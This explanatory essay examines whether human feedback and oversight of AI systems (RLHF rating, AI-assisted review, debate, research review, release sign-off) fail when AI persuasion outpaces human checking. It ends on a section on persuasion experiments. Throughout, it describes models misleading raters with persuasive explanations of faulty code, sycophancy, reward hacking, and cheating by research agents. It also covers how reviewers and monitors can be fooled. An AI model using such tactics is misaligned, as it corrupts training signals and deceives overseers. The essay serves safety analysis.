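# Human feedback on AI systems if superhuman persuasion arrives before other superhuman abilities

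## How human judgement trains and checks AI systems

AI developers rely at many points on people's judgements of their systems' outputs. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is first trained to predict the next fragment of text on a web page, but a good prediction of web text is often a poor answer to a question. Developers therefore use human feedback, meaning people's ratings, comparisons or approvals of a model's outputs, to train the model or to check it. Raters (also called labelers, annotators or evaluators) are people paid to judge outputs. Overseers are people who approve a model's actions, its research or its release.

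People judge AI outputs because nobody knows how to write the goal down. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing a person pairs of short video clips and asking which came closer to one. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), this took about 900 choices and less than an hour of the person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a scoring formula by hand, which produced a less elegant flip. A backflip is easier to recognise than to define. The same seemed true of a helpful answer or a clear summary, but it is less certain for a long program.

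### From comparisons to a trained model

This work led to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people are predicted to prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which applied RLHF to OpenAI's GPT-3, is still the standard example. The researchers used a screening test to hire 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Next the model wrote several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number predicting how much raters would like the answer. The last stage needed no human labels. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the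 answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model's number has a definite meaning. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier application to summaries of Reddit posts, the reward model learned to predict the log odds that raters would pick one summary over another. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

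$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores predict an even split. A lead of one point predicts that 73 per cent of raters will choose A, and a lead of two points predicts 88 per cent. Training then pushes the language model towards answers with a high score, usually, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. The quantity to maximise is

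$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, KL measures how far the model in training (π) has moved from the reference model, and β sets the price of moving.

Neither expression has a term for whether the answer is right, so correctness affects training only to the extent that raters notice it. An instruction to contractors in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) shows this limit: "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." The advice is sensible, since a rater who guesses at what happened off screen adds noise, but it also means that training rewards what raters can see.

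The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) covers later methods such as Direct Preference Optimization, which still uses comparisons but trains the language model on them directly, without a separate reward model. Developers also seldom run the process only once. In production, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they keep updating the preference data and the reward models. Raters can therefore judge a model that earlier verdicts, perhaps their own, have already shaped.

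### The other places where people judge

Human raters also evaluate finished models. Ouyang and colleagues measured their models' success mainly by having their contractors rate outputs on prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. A second group of raters, who had supplied no training data, preferred the new models at about the same rate, which suggests that the result did not depend on the particular tastes of the 40 original contractors. But this comparison would not reveal a weakness that raters in general share, because it would raise a model's score in both training and testing.

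A model that acts as an agent, for example by running commands or making payments, requires other kinds of human judgement. A person may approve its plan, confirm a transaction, watch it work or inspect the result, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that the person sees different information in each role. Someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong setting in a low-level command. If the agent asks for approval only after it has done something irreversible, it is only notifying the person.

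Research is even harder to review. When an AI system runs an experiment and writes it up, the overseer reads the system's own account of its work. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about policing, makes an argument that also applies to research. A human overseeing a narrow tool only has to decide whether its output makes sense in a wider context, but a general-purpose system automates the analysis the human was supposed to contribute. An overseer who redoes that analysis loses the time the system saved.

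Release decisions come last. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes in passing that current safety frameworks and regulations require human oversight. But the person who approves a release will mostly see summaries of evaluations. Some of those evaluations rely on human raters, so the percentages in a summary can reflect raters' mistakes.

### Persuasion, manipulation, sycophancy and reward hacking

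Suppose a model has written a program that merges overlapping bookings for a meeting room. The program correctly merges bookings from 9 to 11 and from 10 to 12 into one block from 9 to 12. But when two bookings overlap, it always uses the end time of the one that starts later. It therefore merges bookings from 9 to 12 and from 10 to 11 into a block from 9 to 11, and the room appears free from 11 to 12 when it is still booked. A rater sees the program alongside the model's explanation of why it works, and has five minutes to decide whether the program is correct.

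The set-up is close to real ones. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave computing and engineering students ten minutes per program, and found in a pilot study that the students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each. Two or three simple tests could easily miss the case where one booking falls inside another.

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fair or unfair. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in this broad sense, which covers both manipulation and rational persuasion through evidence and sound argument. An explanation persuades rationally if it traces the 9-to-12 case step by step, so that the rater sees the wrong output and rejects the program. Manipulation works by deceiving people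 or bypassing their reasoning. A manipulative explanation might claim tests that the model never ran, or bury the faulty line under two pages about time zones until the rater's five minutes run out. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats deception as a special case of manipulation and separates harm in the process from harm in the outcome. On this account, a manipulative explanation wrongs the rater even when the program works.

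Manipulation is hard to separate from legitimate persuasion in practice, as El-Sayed and colleagues admit. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) criticises the idea that manipulation works by bypassing reasoning, because people often accept testimony from a source they trust without conscious reasoning, and testimony is hardly manipulation. A rater who reads that the program passed its tests, and believes it, is accepting testimony. An explanation can also be true in every sentence but leave out the nested booking. These distinctions matter a good deal for judging the model's character but less for the training data, because a mistaken approval is recorded in the same form whatever caused it.

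Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear instead of what is accurate. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, define it broadly as seeking human approval in unwanted ways, while *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) narrows it to endorsing a false belief signalled in the prompt. For example, a rater might write that sorting bookings by start time surely takes care of every overlap, and the model might agree. The model doesn't have to persuade this rater, who already holds the false belief. If a rater has no opinion about sorting, the model can't be sycophantic in this narrow sense, but a good enough explanation may still convince them that sorting is enough.

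Reward hacking means earning a high training score without doing what the designers wanted the score to measure. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. If every possible way of behaving is allowed, including randomised ones, a proxy that really differs from the true reward can meet this condition only when one of the two is constant, and a system can't learn anything from a constant reward.

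In RLHF, a bad output can score well for two reasons, which Wen and colleagues separate by distinguishing whether an output is correct, how humans rate it, and what reward it earns in training. First, the reward model may mispredict the raters' judgements. For example, it might reward length, so the model pads its explanation of the booking program until any rater who saw it would lose patience. Reward models can fail this way even when every label in their training data is correct, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Second, the reward model may predict the raters perfectly while the raters misjudge the program. For example, the explanation might cover exactly the bookings that raters tend to test, so they approve and the score is high. Wen and colleagues consider the second failure more harmful, for a reason that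 seems right: people can reject a bad output if they recognise it, but in this case nobody does.

Sycophancy, manipulation and reward hacking overlap. The same explanation can flatter the rater, manipulate the rater and earn an undeserved score, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) classifies sycophancy as a form of reward hacking. A model can do all of this without planning to, because training makes whatever scored well more likely.

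### When convincing outruns checking

A capability profile describes how strong a system is at each of its skills, relative to people and to its other skills. Profiles can be lopsided. In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*). Superhuman persuasion means persuading better than the most skilled people do, and any claim about it needs to specify the setting. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI already persuades better than expert humans in that setting. However, changing a member of the public's mind on a policy question is different from convincing a rater about a program.

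Unlike Altman, a commenter on the LessWrong post *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do* guesses that superhuman mathematics and programming will arrive long before superhuman persuasion, because answers in those fields can be verified, while the feedback loop for persuasion seems long. The commenter then partly withdraws the guess because language models already argue rather well.

For human feedback, the exact order in which superhuman abilities arrive matters less than whether a model's skill at convincing people exceeds both its other skills and people's means of checking its work. The scenario requires both gaps. If the model programmed as well as it explained, its confident explanations would mostly be true, and raters who believed them would mostly be right. If checking were easy, the explanation would hardly affect the rating, because the rater could enter the 9-to-12 booking and see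 what happened. A model may be an outstanding mathematician and still fit the scenario on any kind of task where it makes errors that its explanations can hide.

This problem can arise even if the model has no hostile aims. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) links a system's incentive to influence people to its ability to do so. A system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to do so, even if it directly optimises human feedback, whereas one with little effect on people gains little by trying. As a model becomes more persuasive, persuasion therefore becomes a better way to earn reward, even if the training method stays the same.

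### A hard task and a convinced judge

The more familiar worry about human feedback is that tasks will become too difficult for people to judge. Another is that AI systems will learn to mislead the people judging them. OpenAI raised both in a 2017 announcement. It warned that evaluators who don't understand a task well may give less helpful feedback, and it also described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera. The evaluator had no trouble understanding that task, but mistook what the robot did for a grasp.

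*When Your AIs Deceive You*, a theoretical study of training for what looks good to a human, formalises the difference between a confused judge and a deceived one. Scott Emmons explained the theory in episode *33* of the interview podcast AXRP (2024). It defines E+ as the amount by which the human overestimates what is happening. One of the two conditions for "deceptive inflation" is that the system's behaviour raises E+ above its level under the optimal policy, which is the behaviour that best serves the human's actual preferences. A deceived judge therefore errs upwards, while one who is only confused may guess too low as often as too high.

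The formula for the reward model shows how this affects training. In an example with invented numbers, 100 raters compare the faulty booking program with a correct one. If the task is simply too hard for them, they choose almost at random, and perhaps 52 pick the faulty program. The log odds are 0.08, so the reward model scores the two programs almost equally and training barely favours either. If the faulty program instead comes with an explanation that convinces 90 of the 100 raters, the log odds rise to 2.2. The reward model learns this preference accurately, and training moves the model firmly towards faulty programs with explanations of that kind. Adding a thousand raters would only make the estimate of 2.2 more precise.

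Uncertain raters tend to be noticeable because they disagree, run out of time or report that they cannot tell. An overseer who cannot follow a plan can refuse to approve it. Raters who have been convinced agree with each other, answer quickly and report high confidence, as a developer would hope to see in good data. An overseer who has been convinced has no reason to hesitate before approving a plan.

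There is no sharp line between raters being unsure and raters being persuaded. Persuasion works only when a task is somewhat difficult to judge, since no explanation will convince a rater that two and two make five. A five-minute limit makes even ordinary tasks difficult. Unsure raters also fall back on shortcuts rather than choosing purely at random, and these shortcuts favour long or assertive answers. Raters could therefore go from unsure to persuaded within a single training run. They would start with a slight preference for the more assertive answer, the reward model would learn that preference, and answers would grow more assertive until few raters still felt unsure.

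## Finding where a safety plan relies on people being hard to persuade

A developer can check a plan for this weakness before running any experiments by looking for decision points, which are places where a person's verdict changes what a model learns, what it may do next or whether it is released to the public. Most plans have several. For the booking program, one rater compares it with a rival program, other raters later score the finished model, and an overseer reads a report that includes their average score.

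Three questions apply at every decision point:

1. Does the judge read text that the model wrote?
2. Can the judge reach a verdict without relying on the model's argument?
3. Would a wrong verdict come to light before it did harm?

Model-written text includes the explanation itself, comments in code, chart captions and summaries written by a second model. A plan can reasonably have people read this text, since honest explanations help them judge, but reading it gives the model a way to persuade them. A judge who reads none of it can still be fooled, as the evaluator was when the robot hand hovered between the object and the camera.

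A check counts only if the actual judge can carry it out in the time the plan allows. One way to find out is to hide the model's explanation and ask the judge how they would tell whether the output is right. For example, a rater judging booking software has an independent check if they would enter a booking that falls within the time of another and look at the result, but not if they would only see whether the model's reasoning holds up. Running tests that the model chose is a partly independent check, because the model may have left out the case that fails.

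A developer can discover the raters' mistakes by later testing the model on bookings with known answers, and can then limit the harm by retraining it, but nobody can recall a payment that an agent has sent to a stranger.

A plan relies on people being hard to persuade wherever the judge reads the model's text and has no other way to reach a verdict. How much harm that reliance could do depends on how soon errors are discovered. The questions also apply to any evidence the judge relies on, such as the raters' scores behind a release decision.

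### Five plans compared

| Plan | Does the judge read the model's text? | Can the judge do without its argument? | Do errors show before harm? | Where the plan relies on resistance to persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating answers | Yes | Often for code and facts, rarely for advice or long reports | Sometimes, through later tests | Any answer the rater has no time or means to check |
| Rating with AI assistance | Yes, from the model and its critic | More often, because the critic can point to a specific flaw | Sometimes, through later tests | When the critic finds nothing wrong |
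| Judging debates | Yes, almost nothing else | Only if the dispute narrows to something the judge can check | In trials with known answers; less often in use | When the dispute ends in a matter of judgement |
| Human review of AI-made alignment research | Yes, including code, charts and conclusions | For the results, often; for what they mean, seldom | Often not | In deciding what the results imply |
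| Human sign-off on releases | Yes, mostly summaries | Seldom for the risks that matter most | Not for severe harm | In nearly every part of the decision |

The argument for AI assistance is that people can check a reported problem more easily than they can find one themselves. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, alignment researcher Jan Leike said that people miss subtle bugs in a large code base, but can judge a possible bug much more easily if a second model points to it. The rater can inspect the line in question, which protects them from false bug reports. But if the second model reports no bugs, the rater has nothing specific to inspect. That report is only more text from a model, so a rater who approves the code because of it is trusting the second model.

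Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite answers before a judge, is also meant to reduce the problem to a question a person can settle. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt that debate can always do this. Suppose the dispute comes down to whether an experiment on a small, specially built model bears on the safety of a much larger one. That question is narrower than the original, but experts may still disagree about the answer, and the judge may side with the better arguer.

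Alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend, mixes both kinds of question. Researchers can check whether code runs by running it. But judging whether a set of honesty tests would reveal a dishonest model is what Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, call a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning that it has no clear criteria and human judgement about it is systematically flawed. Their argument applies even if the model isn't plotting against its developers, because training on reviewers' approval removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. Some of those errors may be unlike any that people make. For example, an AI doing alignment research might save a test for hidden aims as scheming_test.py, and so tip off the model it is testing.

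A reviewer can't set the fuzzy parts aside for closer reading, either. A reader commenting on Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) points out that a model makes dozens of fuzzy judgements during routine work, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention. Checking every one would mean redoing the research.

This plan depends much less on reviewers if evaluations fixed in advance determine whether a method works. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that looked for ways to train faults such as deception and sycophancy out of a model. Their methods were judged by such evaluations, so a persuasive write-up could not help. The best of these methods beat ideas from 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours each, though each human offered a single idea and had no chance to refine it. The study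 excluded the 2.4 per cent of cases in which it detected cheating. An agent could still have exploited the evaluations in a way the detectors missed, but that would have meant exploiting a measurement rather than persuading a reviewer, and people can take their time inspecting a measurement. This approach covers only faults that people already know how to measure.

Release decisions fare worst because they need all the fuzzy judgements at once. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an overseer with ten AI-written papers, each offering evidence that the next model is not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Suppose, for illustration, that the overseer starts with even odds and that each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is honest as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds of honesty rise to 2<sup>10</sup> to 1, which leaves about a 0.1 per cent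 chance of scheming. If all ten rest on one shared assumption, they may be worth no more than a single paper, which would leave a 33 per cent chance. An overseer who wrongly treated the papers as independent would therefore badly underestimate the risk, even if every paper were accurate. In most sciences later experiments expose such a mistake, but here the developer may have released the model by then.

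### The exchange under Leike's proposal

The idea behind the row on research review dates back at least to Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), written while he was at OpenAI. It proposed that people could build an AI system just good enough and trustworthy enough to do alignment research on its successors, rather than solve alignment themselves. The proposal depends on people recognising good work. Leike wrote that "evaluation is often easier than generation", and asked what the best of 100 ideas from a future language model would look like, or the best of 1,000,000. He thought that RLHF and its extensions might suffice if people can recognise a good proposal, perhaps with trusted AI help.

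But somebody has to pick the best of the million, and they will pick the one that impresses them most. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, made this objection in the comments under *A minimal viable product for alignment*. He argued that selecting strategies that look promising to a reviewer also selects strategies that fool the reviewer. He called this a Goodhart problem, after the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once somebody optimises for it. When this is the main difficulty, he denied that evaluation is easier than generation.

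Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 backflip paper, replied that this depends on the field. He said that recognising a good answer is far easier than finding one in mathematics, physics and computer science, while other fields depend entirely on complicated judgements. He placed alignment somewhere in the middle. Wentworth answered that evaluation is easy in exactly those fields that have precise formulations of their central concepts, which alignment lacks. Christiano kept his view, arguing that people can also recognise a good formulation more easily than they can invent one.

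Another commenter tried to quantify the worry. They supposed that, of all possible 10,000-bit texts, 2<sup>200</sup> are alignment proposals that look promising to a reviewer, while only 2<sup>100</sup> are correct. A system that produces promising proposals at random will almost never produce a correct one. It needs another 100 bits of selection for truth, each halving the set of candidates, and selecting further for appearance won't provide them. Human researchers do better because trying to find the truth already limits them to a small, mostly sound subset of the persuasive ideas.

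Christiano then asked which of two claims the commenter meant. One was that AI systems will be much better at persuasion than humans, relative to how good they are at alignment. The other was that anybody, human or machine, would find it easier to write a convincing proposal than a correct one. He took the commenter to mean the second. Christiano was sceptical of the commenter's argument and had raised the first claim only as a possible reading of it, and the participants never really discussed that claim.

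Christiano answered the claim about convincing proposals by saying that fooling people is obviously easier than doing good work when evaluations are short. He expected good work to rapidly become easier when evaluations are long and well-informed critics point out holes. Someone who replied later agreed that time helps but doubted that it helps enough, and guessed that there would be 2<sup>300</sup> convincing proposals under the brief reviews of a training loop, 2<sup>250</sup> if Christiano had a day to think, 2<sup>200</sup> after a month and 2<sup>150</sup> after five years. By those guesses, there would still be about a million billion convincing proposals for each correct one after five years of review.

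None of these figures is a measurement. Wentworth's own version of the counting argument considered every possible ten-page document. Christiano objected that this argument would count equally against human authors, and that it left out how good the reviewer is. Wentworth said that human authors can trust their own process of thought, while a reviewer of an AI's proposal sees only the output. They agreed that a crux of their disagreement was whether a better reviewer makes delegation safer or makes little difference until the reviewer is nearly perfect.

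I would side with Christiano on that question but with Wentworth on what follows for training.

Better reviewers reject more bad proposals, and nothing in the counting contradicts that. But training uses short evaluations, and Christiano himself says people are easier to fool in those.

The claim that judging is easier than producing is true of most outputs in most fields, but it is much less secure for outputs that a training process has selected because they passed the judge. Christiano held that recognising a good cipher is easier than devising one, and that the same goes for attacks on ciphers. A commenter replied that learning to recognise a good cipher took people perhaps ten times the effort of designing the encryption standard AES, and that nobody has yet proved AES secure. Christiano's point about attacks still seems correct, but it helps only if somebody is devising attacks.

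Leike agreed that people will eventually find it very hard to tell good AI-written proposals from bad ones that look good. He wrote that RLHF alone would work only if people almost never accepted a bad proposal. Rejecting good ones matters less, since a developer can pay for more computation and generate others. He thought people were unlikely to meet that standard and put his hopes in AI-assisted evaluation. He had also argued in the post that if people can't judge proposals, human proposals will stall too. A commenter's reply seems right: human proposals contain honest mistakes, but nothing has selected them to look secure when they aren't.

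Wentworth later guessed, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, that the root of their disagreement is Christiano's belief that verifying solutions is generally easy. In the thread, Christiano had made the weaker claim that recognition can be hard and still be easier than generation. The difference matters to someone approving a plan, because they need to judge it correctly, and being better at reviewing plans than at writing them doesn't guarantee that.

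By January 2026 Leike had moved to Anthropic and grown more optimistic, partly for reasons that don't bear on the dispute. His *Alignment is not solved* reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite much of a year's work on them. But it argues that researchers have made many parts of alignment measurable, and that they will still be able to read and understand a human-level AI researcher's work because it is in their own field. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) proposes a similar sequence, in which AI systems do the empirical research first and the results help people automate the conceptual research safely. Both approaches start with work that reviewers can judge by something other than an argument. However, reviewers who can understand a paper may still miss what it leaves out.

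### Which ability comes first

In October 2023, Altman predicted that superhuman persuasion would arrive well before superhuman general intelligence, and warned that this "may lead to some very strange outcomes" (University of Birmingham, *Super-persuasive AI*). He made the prediction in a one-sentence social media post and gave no reasons in it.

People who expect AI to become superhuman at mathematics and programming before persuasion argue that work in those fields can be verified quickly, while feedback on persuasion is slow. They also argue that evolution has had a long time to make humans good at persuading, which leaves a machine less room to excel. People also push back when they notice an attempt to manipulate them. On this view, even the most gifted persuaders owe much of their success to finding the right audience at the right moment.

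These are decent arguments about politics, but they are much weaker for a rating task. The rater is there to give a verdict, the format never changes, and every comparison provides feedback on what convinces people. The reward model can then estimate that feedback instantly, as often as training requires. A rater also has little reason to resist an explanation that seems merely helpful. Whatever the limit on human charisma, a model only needs to persuade a rater with five minutes to spare to approve a faulty program.

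The record to late 2026 fits neither forecast well, because strong abilities in persuasion, mathematics and hacking arrived at around the same time. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI had begun to out-persuade expert humans in text conversations. By then, models had also become among the best at mathematics and at breaking into computer systems. Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing, and quotes Altman as saying that models are "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities".

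Neither result settles whether a particular rater is safe. A model's reputation in mathematics may even make its medical advice more convincing without making it easier to check. Each task needs its own comparison between how well the model persuades and how well the judges can check its answers.

| | The model persuades weakly on this task | The model persuades strongly on this task |
|---|---|---|
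| **People can check the task** | All five plans can work, with ordinary mistakes. | All five can still work, provided that judges carry out the check and don't accept the explanation in its place. |
| **People cannot check the task** | Ratings are noisy. Assistance and debate may help. Research review and release sign-off survive only if reviewers can refuse when unsure. | Rating answers, research review and release sign-off fail. Assistance and debate survive only where they break the task into parts that people can check. |

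One plan can occupy several cells. A rater is in the top row when running the booking program, but in the bottom row when reading the model's advice about which booking system the company should buy. Release sign-off rarely reaches the top row for severe risks, because nobody can safely test for them by releasing the model. A developer can move a task between rows by giving judges more time, better tools or a smaller question. Making the model less persuasive is harder, since much of what makes an explanation persuasive also makes it useful.

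### What the precautions cost if the danger never comes

Suppose persuasion never does outrun checking. A developer who prepared for it will have spent money and time on a threat that failed to appear, and whether that was wasteful depends on the precaution. Let C be its cost, B the value of the ordinary mistakes it catches anyway, p the chance that persuasion outruns checking on the task, and L the loss the precaution would then prevent. The precaution is worth taking if

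$$B + pL > C$$

Running the booking program on a few awkward cases takes minutes and catches accidental bugs, so B may exceed C even if p is zero. Choosing an evaluation before the research starts also stops human researchers from picking the test that makes their results look best, so both measures may be worth adopting whatever one believes about superhuman persuasion.

Other precautions are worth taking only if the danger is real. Withholding explanations from raters removes honest help along with misleading help, and may make their ratings worse. Refusing all AI-made research that people can't independently verify would be a bigger loss. *Alignment is not solved* mentions an informal poll in which alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 per cent of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. A ban on such help would slow the work that might make checking easier.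 Delaying a release can also hurt a developer a great deal, and the delay catches nothing if the developer's safety evidence was already sound.

Whether to use these expensive measures depends on p and L. Nobody knows p with any precision, but decisions are easier to rank by L. A wrong rating on a booking program does little harm and a developer can correct it, while a wrong release decision may be impossible to reverse. A sensible developer would therefore use the cheap checks everywhere and reserve the expensive ones for decisions where the judge has only the model's argument to go on and nobody would notice a mistake until it was too late to correct. If a new test later lets people independently check one of those decisions, the developer can drop the expensive measure there.

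## Measuring how far a model can move people's opinions

Most of what researchers know about AI persuasion comes from experiments on political opinion. The participants resemble raters in some ways, because they earn a small fee, read a model's text for a few minutes and then record a judgement.

### How a persuasion experiment works

A participant reads a statement, such as "The government should invest in high-speed rail," and rates their agreement from 0 to 100. Software randomly assigns them to a conversation with a persuader or to a neutral control conversation. Afterwards, they rate the statement again.

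Random assignment keeps the groups alike, so a persuader doesn't seem more effective just because it talked to more suggestible people. People often give a slightly different answer the second time they are asked, and the control conversation accounts for changes like this that have nothing to do with the argument. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which tested whether AI could get people to sign petitions, control participants used the same chat interface but discussed fluoride, recycling, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners.

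Suppose both groups start at an average of 45, and the persuaded group ends at 60 while the control group ends at 47. The effect is the gap between the final averages, 13 percentage points. Real groups never start exactly level, so researchers estimate the gap with a regression, which in simplified form is

$$\text{after} = \alpha + \beta\,\text{before} + \tau_{\text{group}} + u_{\text{persuader}} + v_{\text{participant}} + \varepsilon$$

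Here τ is the effect of talking to a given kind of persuader instead of having the control conversation, and β adjusts for each participant's initial opinion. The terms u and v allow for some persuaders being better than others and some participants being easier to persuade. Without them, fifty conversations with one gifted debater would count as fifty independent pieces of evidence about debaters.

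### AI against laypeople, debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues used this design in 2025 and 2026 to compare AI systems with increasingly skilled humans. They ran four preregistered studies (they published their plans before collecting data), in which AI systems and humans tried to persuade 6,923 people in 18,978 text conversations. In three of the studies the topic was one of ten positions on UK policy, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or a machine.

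| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Recruited online | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | World championship competitors, with about an hour and a half of live practice | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 career conversations, and a week to prepare the issues | 5.9 |

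In the first two studies, the AI systems moved opinion by about 14 points relative to the control conversation. No individual human did better than the AI. The humans within each group differed little, with a pooled standard deviation of 0.7 points, so the averages don't seem to hide a few exceptional persuaders. By the definition used here, this is superhuman persuasion in short text conversations between strangers, at least compared with the people tested. The researchers acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, as might anyone the listener already trusts.

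The humans had strong incentives, including bonuses of £1,000, but the chat interface may have slowed them down. They could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. The researchers needed these rules to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations.

Coaching hardly helped elite debaters, who received a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. Their effect rose by an estimated 1.0 point, which the researchers could not distinguish from no improvement, and they remained about four points behind the AI. Relying more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts didn't seem to help either. Human persuaders reported doing this in 71 per cent of their conversations, and the AI's lead over them in those conversations was 6.0 points.

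The fourth study measured donations, because people can move an opinion slider without giving anything up. After talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity over seven years. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The earlier petition research had shown that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated, so the AI's effect on attitudes did not guarantee that it would increase donations.

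Most of the effect on opinions faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the three opinion studies re-rated their attitudes five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up.

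The fading of a model's persuasive effect does little to protect training data, because a rater records a verdict minutes after reading the explanation. It may help more when an overseer can wait before deciding, but someone who has forgotten a persuasive argument hasn't necessarily worked out what was wrong with it.

### Why the AI was more persuasive

The AI systems' messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while an elite debater wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested AI systems limited to roughly the debaters' message length and response speed.

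The models followed instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers set a new target each day:

$$\ell_t = \frac{E - p_t M_t}{1 - p_t}$$

E is the debaters' average message length, M<sub>t</sub> is the model's average so far, and p<sub>t</sub> is the share of the planned conversations already collected. For example, if the debaters average 51 words and a model has averaged 60 at the halfway point, its next target is 42 words, or (51 − 0.5 × 60)/0.5. The constrained systems averaged 55 words and 92 seconds per message, and they only tied with the coached debaters.

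The researchers limited length and speed at the same time, so this comparison doesn't show which mattered more. The limits also reduced the number of fact-checkable claims the AI made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of the strength of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points, while their sense of being understood fell by only about 7.

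Across 13 human and AI conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in average persuasive effect. After adjusting for it, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between AI and human persuaders. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

There are only thirteen averages, and the researchers did not assign the number of claims at random, so something else that varies with the number of claims could be responsible. They offer three explanations, which would affect raters differently. Each claim might persuade people a little. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person. Or people might take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, in which case a rater could approve a long explanation of the booking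 program without properly considering any of its points.

### Inaccurate claims and the feeling of being lied to

The number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in persuasion, less than the total number of claims did. If people had discounted false claims, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasive effect.

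The most important result for human feedback is that people's sense of being lied to was barely related to how inaccurate their partner's claims were. After each conversation, participants rated how far their partner had "lied or made things up". This rating had a correlation of 0.05 with the actual share of inaccurate claims, so differences in accuracy accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in the ratings. Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

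An automated system checked the claims, and its mistakes would have weakened the correlation, though probably only slightly. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, a similar system's accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. If the errors were random and of about that size, correcting for them would raise the correlation only from 0.05 to 0.06. A better reason for caution is that nobody had asked the participants to look for mistakes. They were discussing politics, and some may have noticed individual falsehoods without this affecting their rating of the whole conversation.

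Even so, the result undermines a common reason for trusting human feedback, the belief that people can sense when something is wrong even if they can't say what. Participants' sense that their partner was lying was almost unrelated to whether the claims were true. If the same holds for raters, asking them whether an explanation felt honest would not identify the misleading ones.

### How training makes a model more persuasive

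The earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. It compared how a model's size, training, instructions and knowledge of the person affected how persuasive it was.

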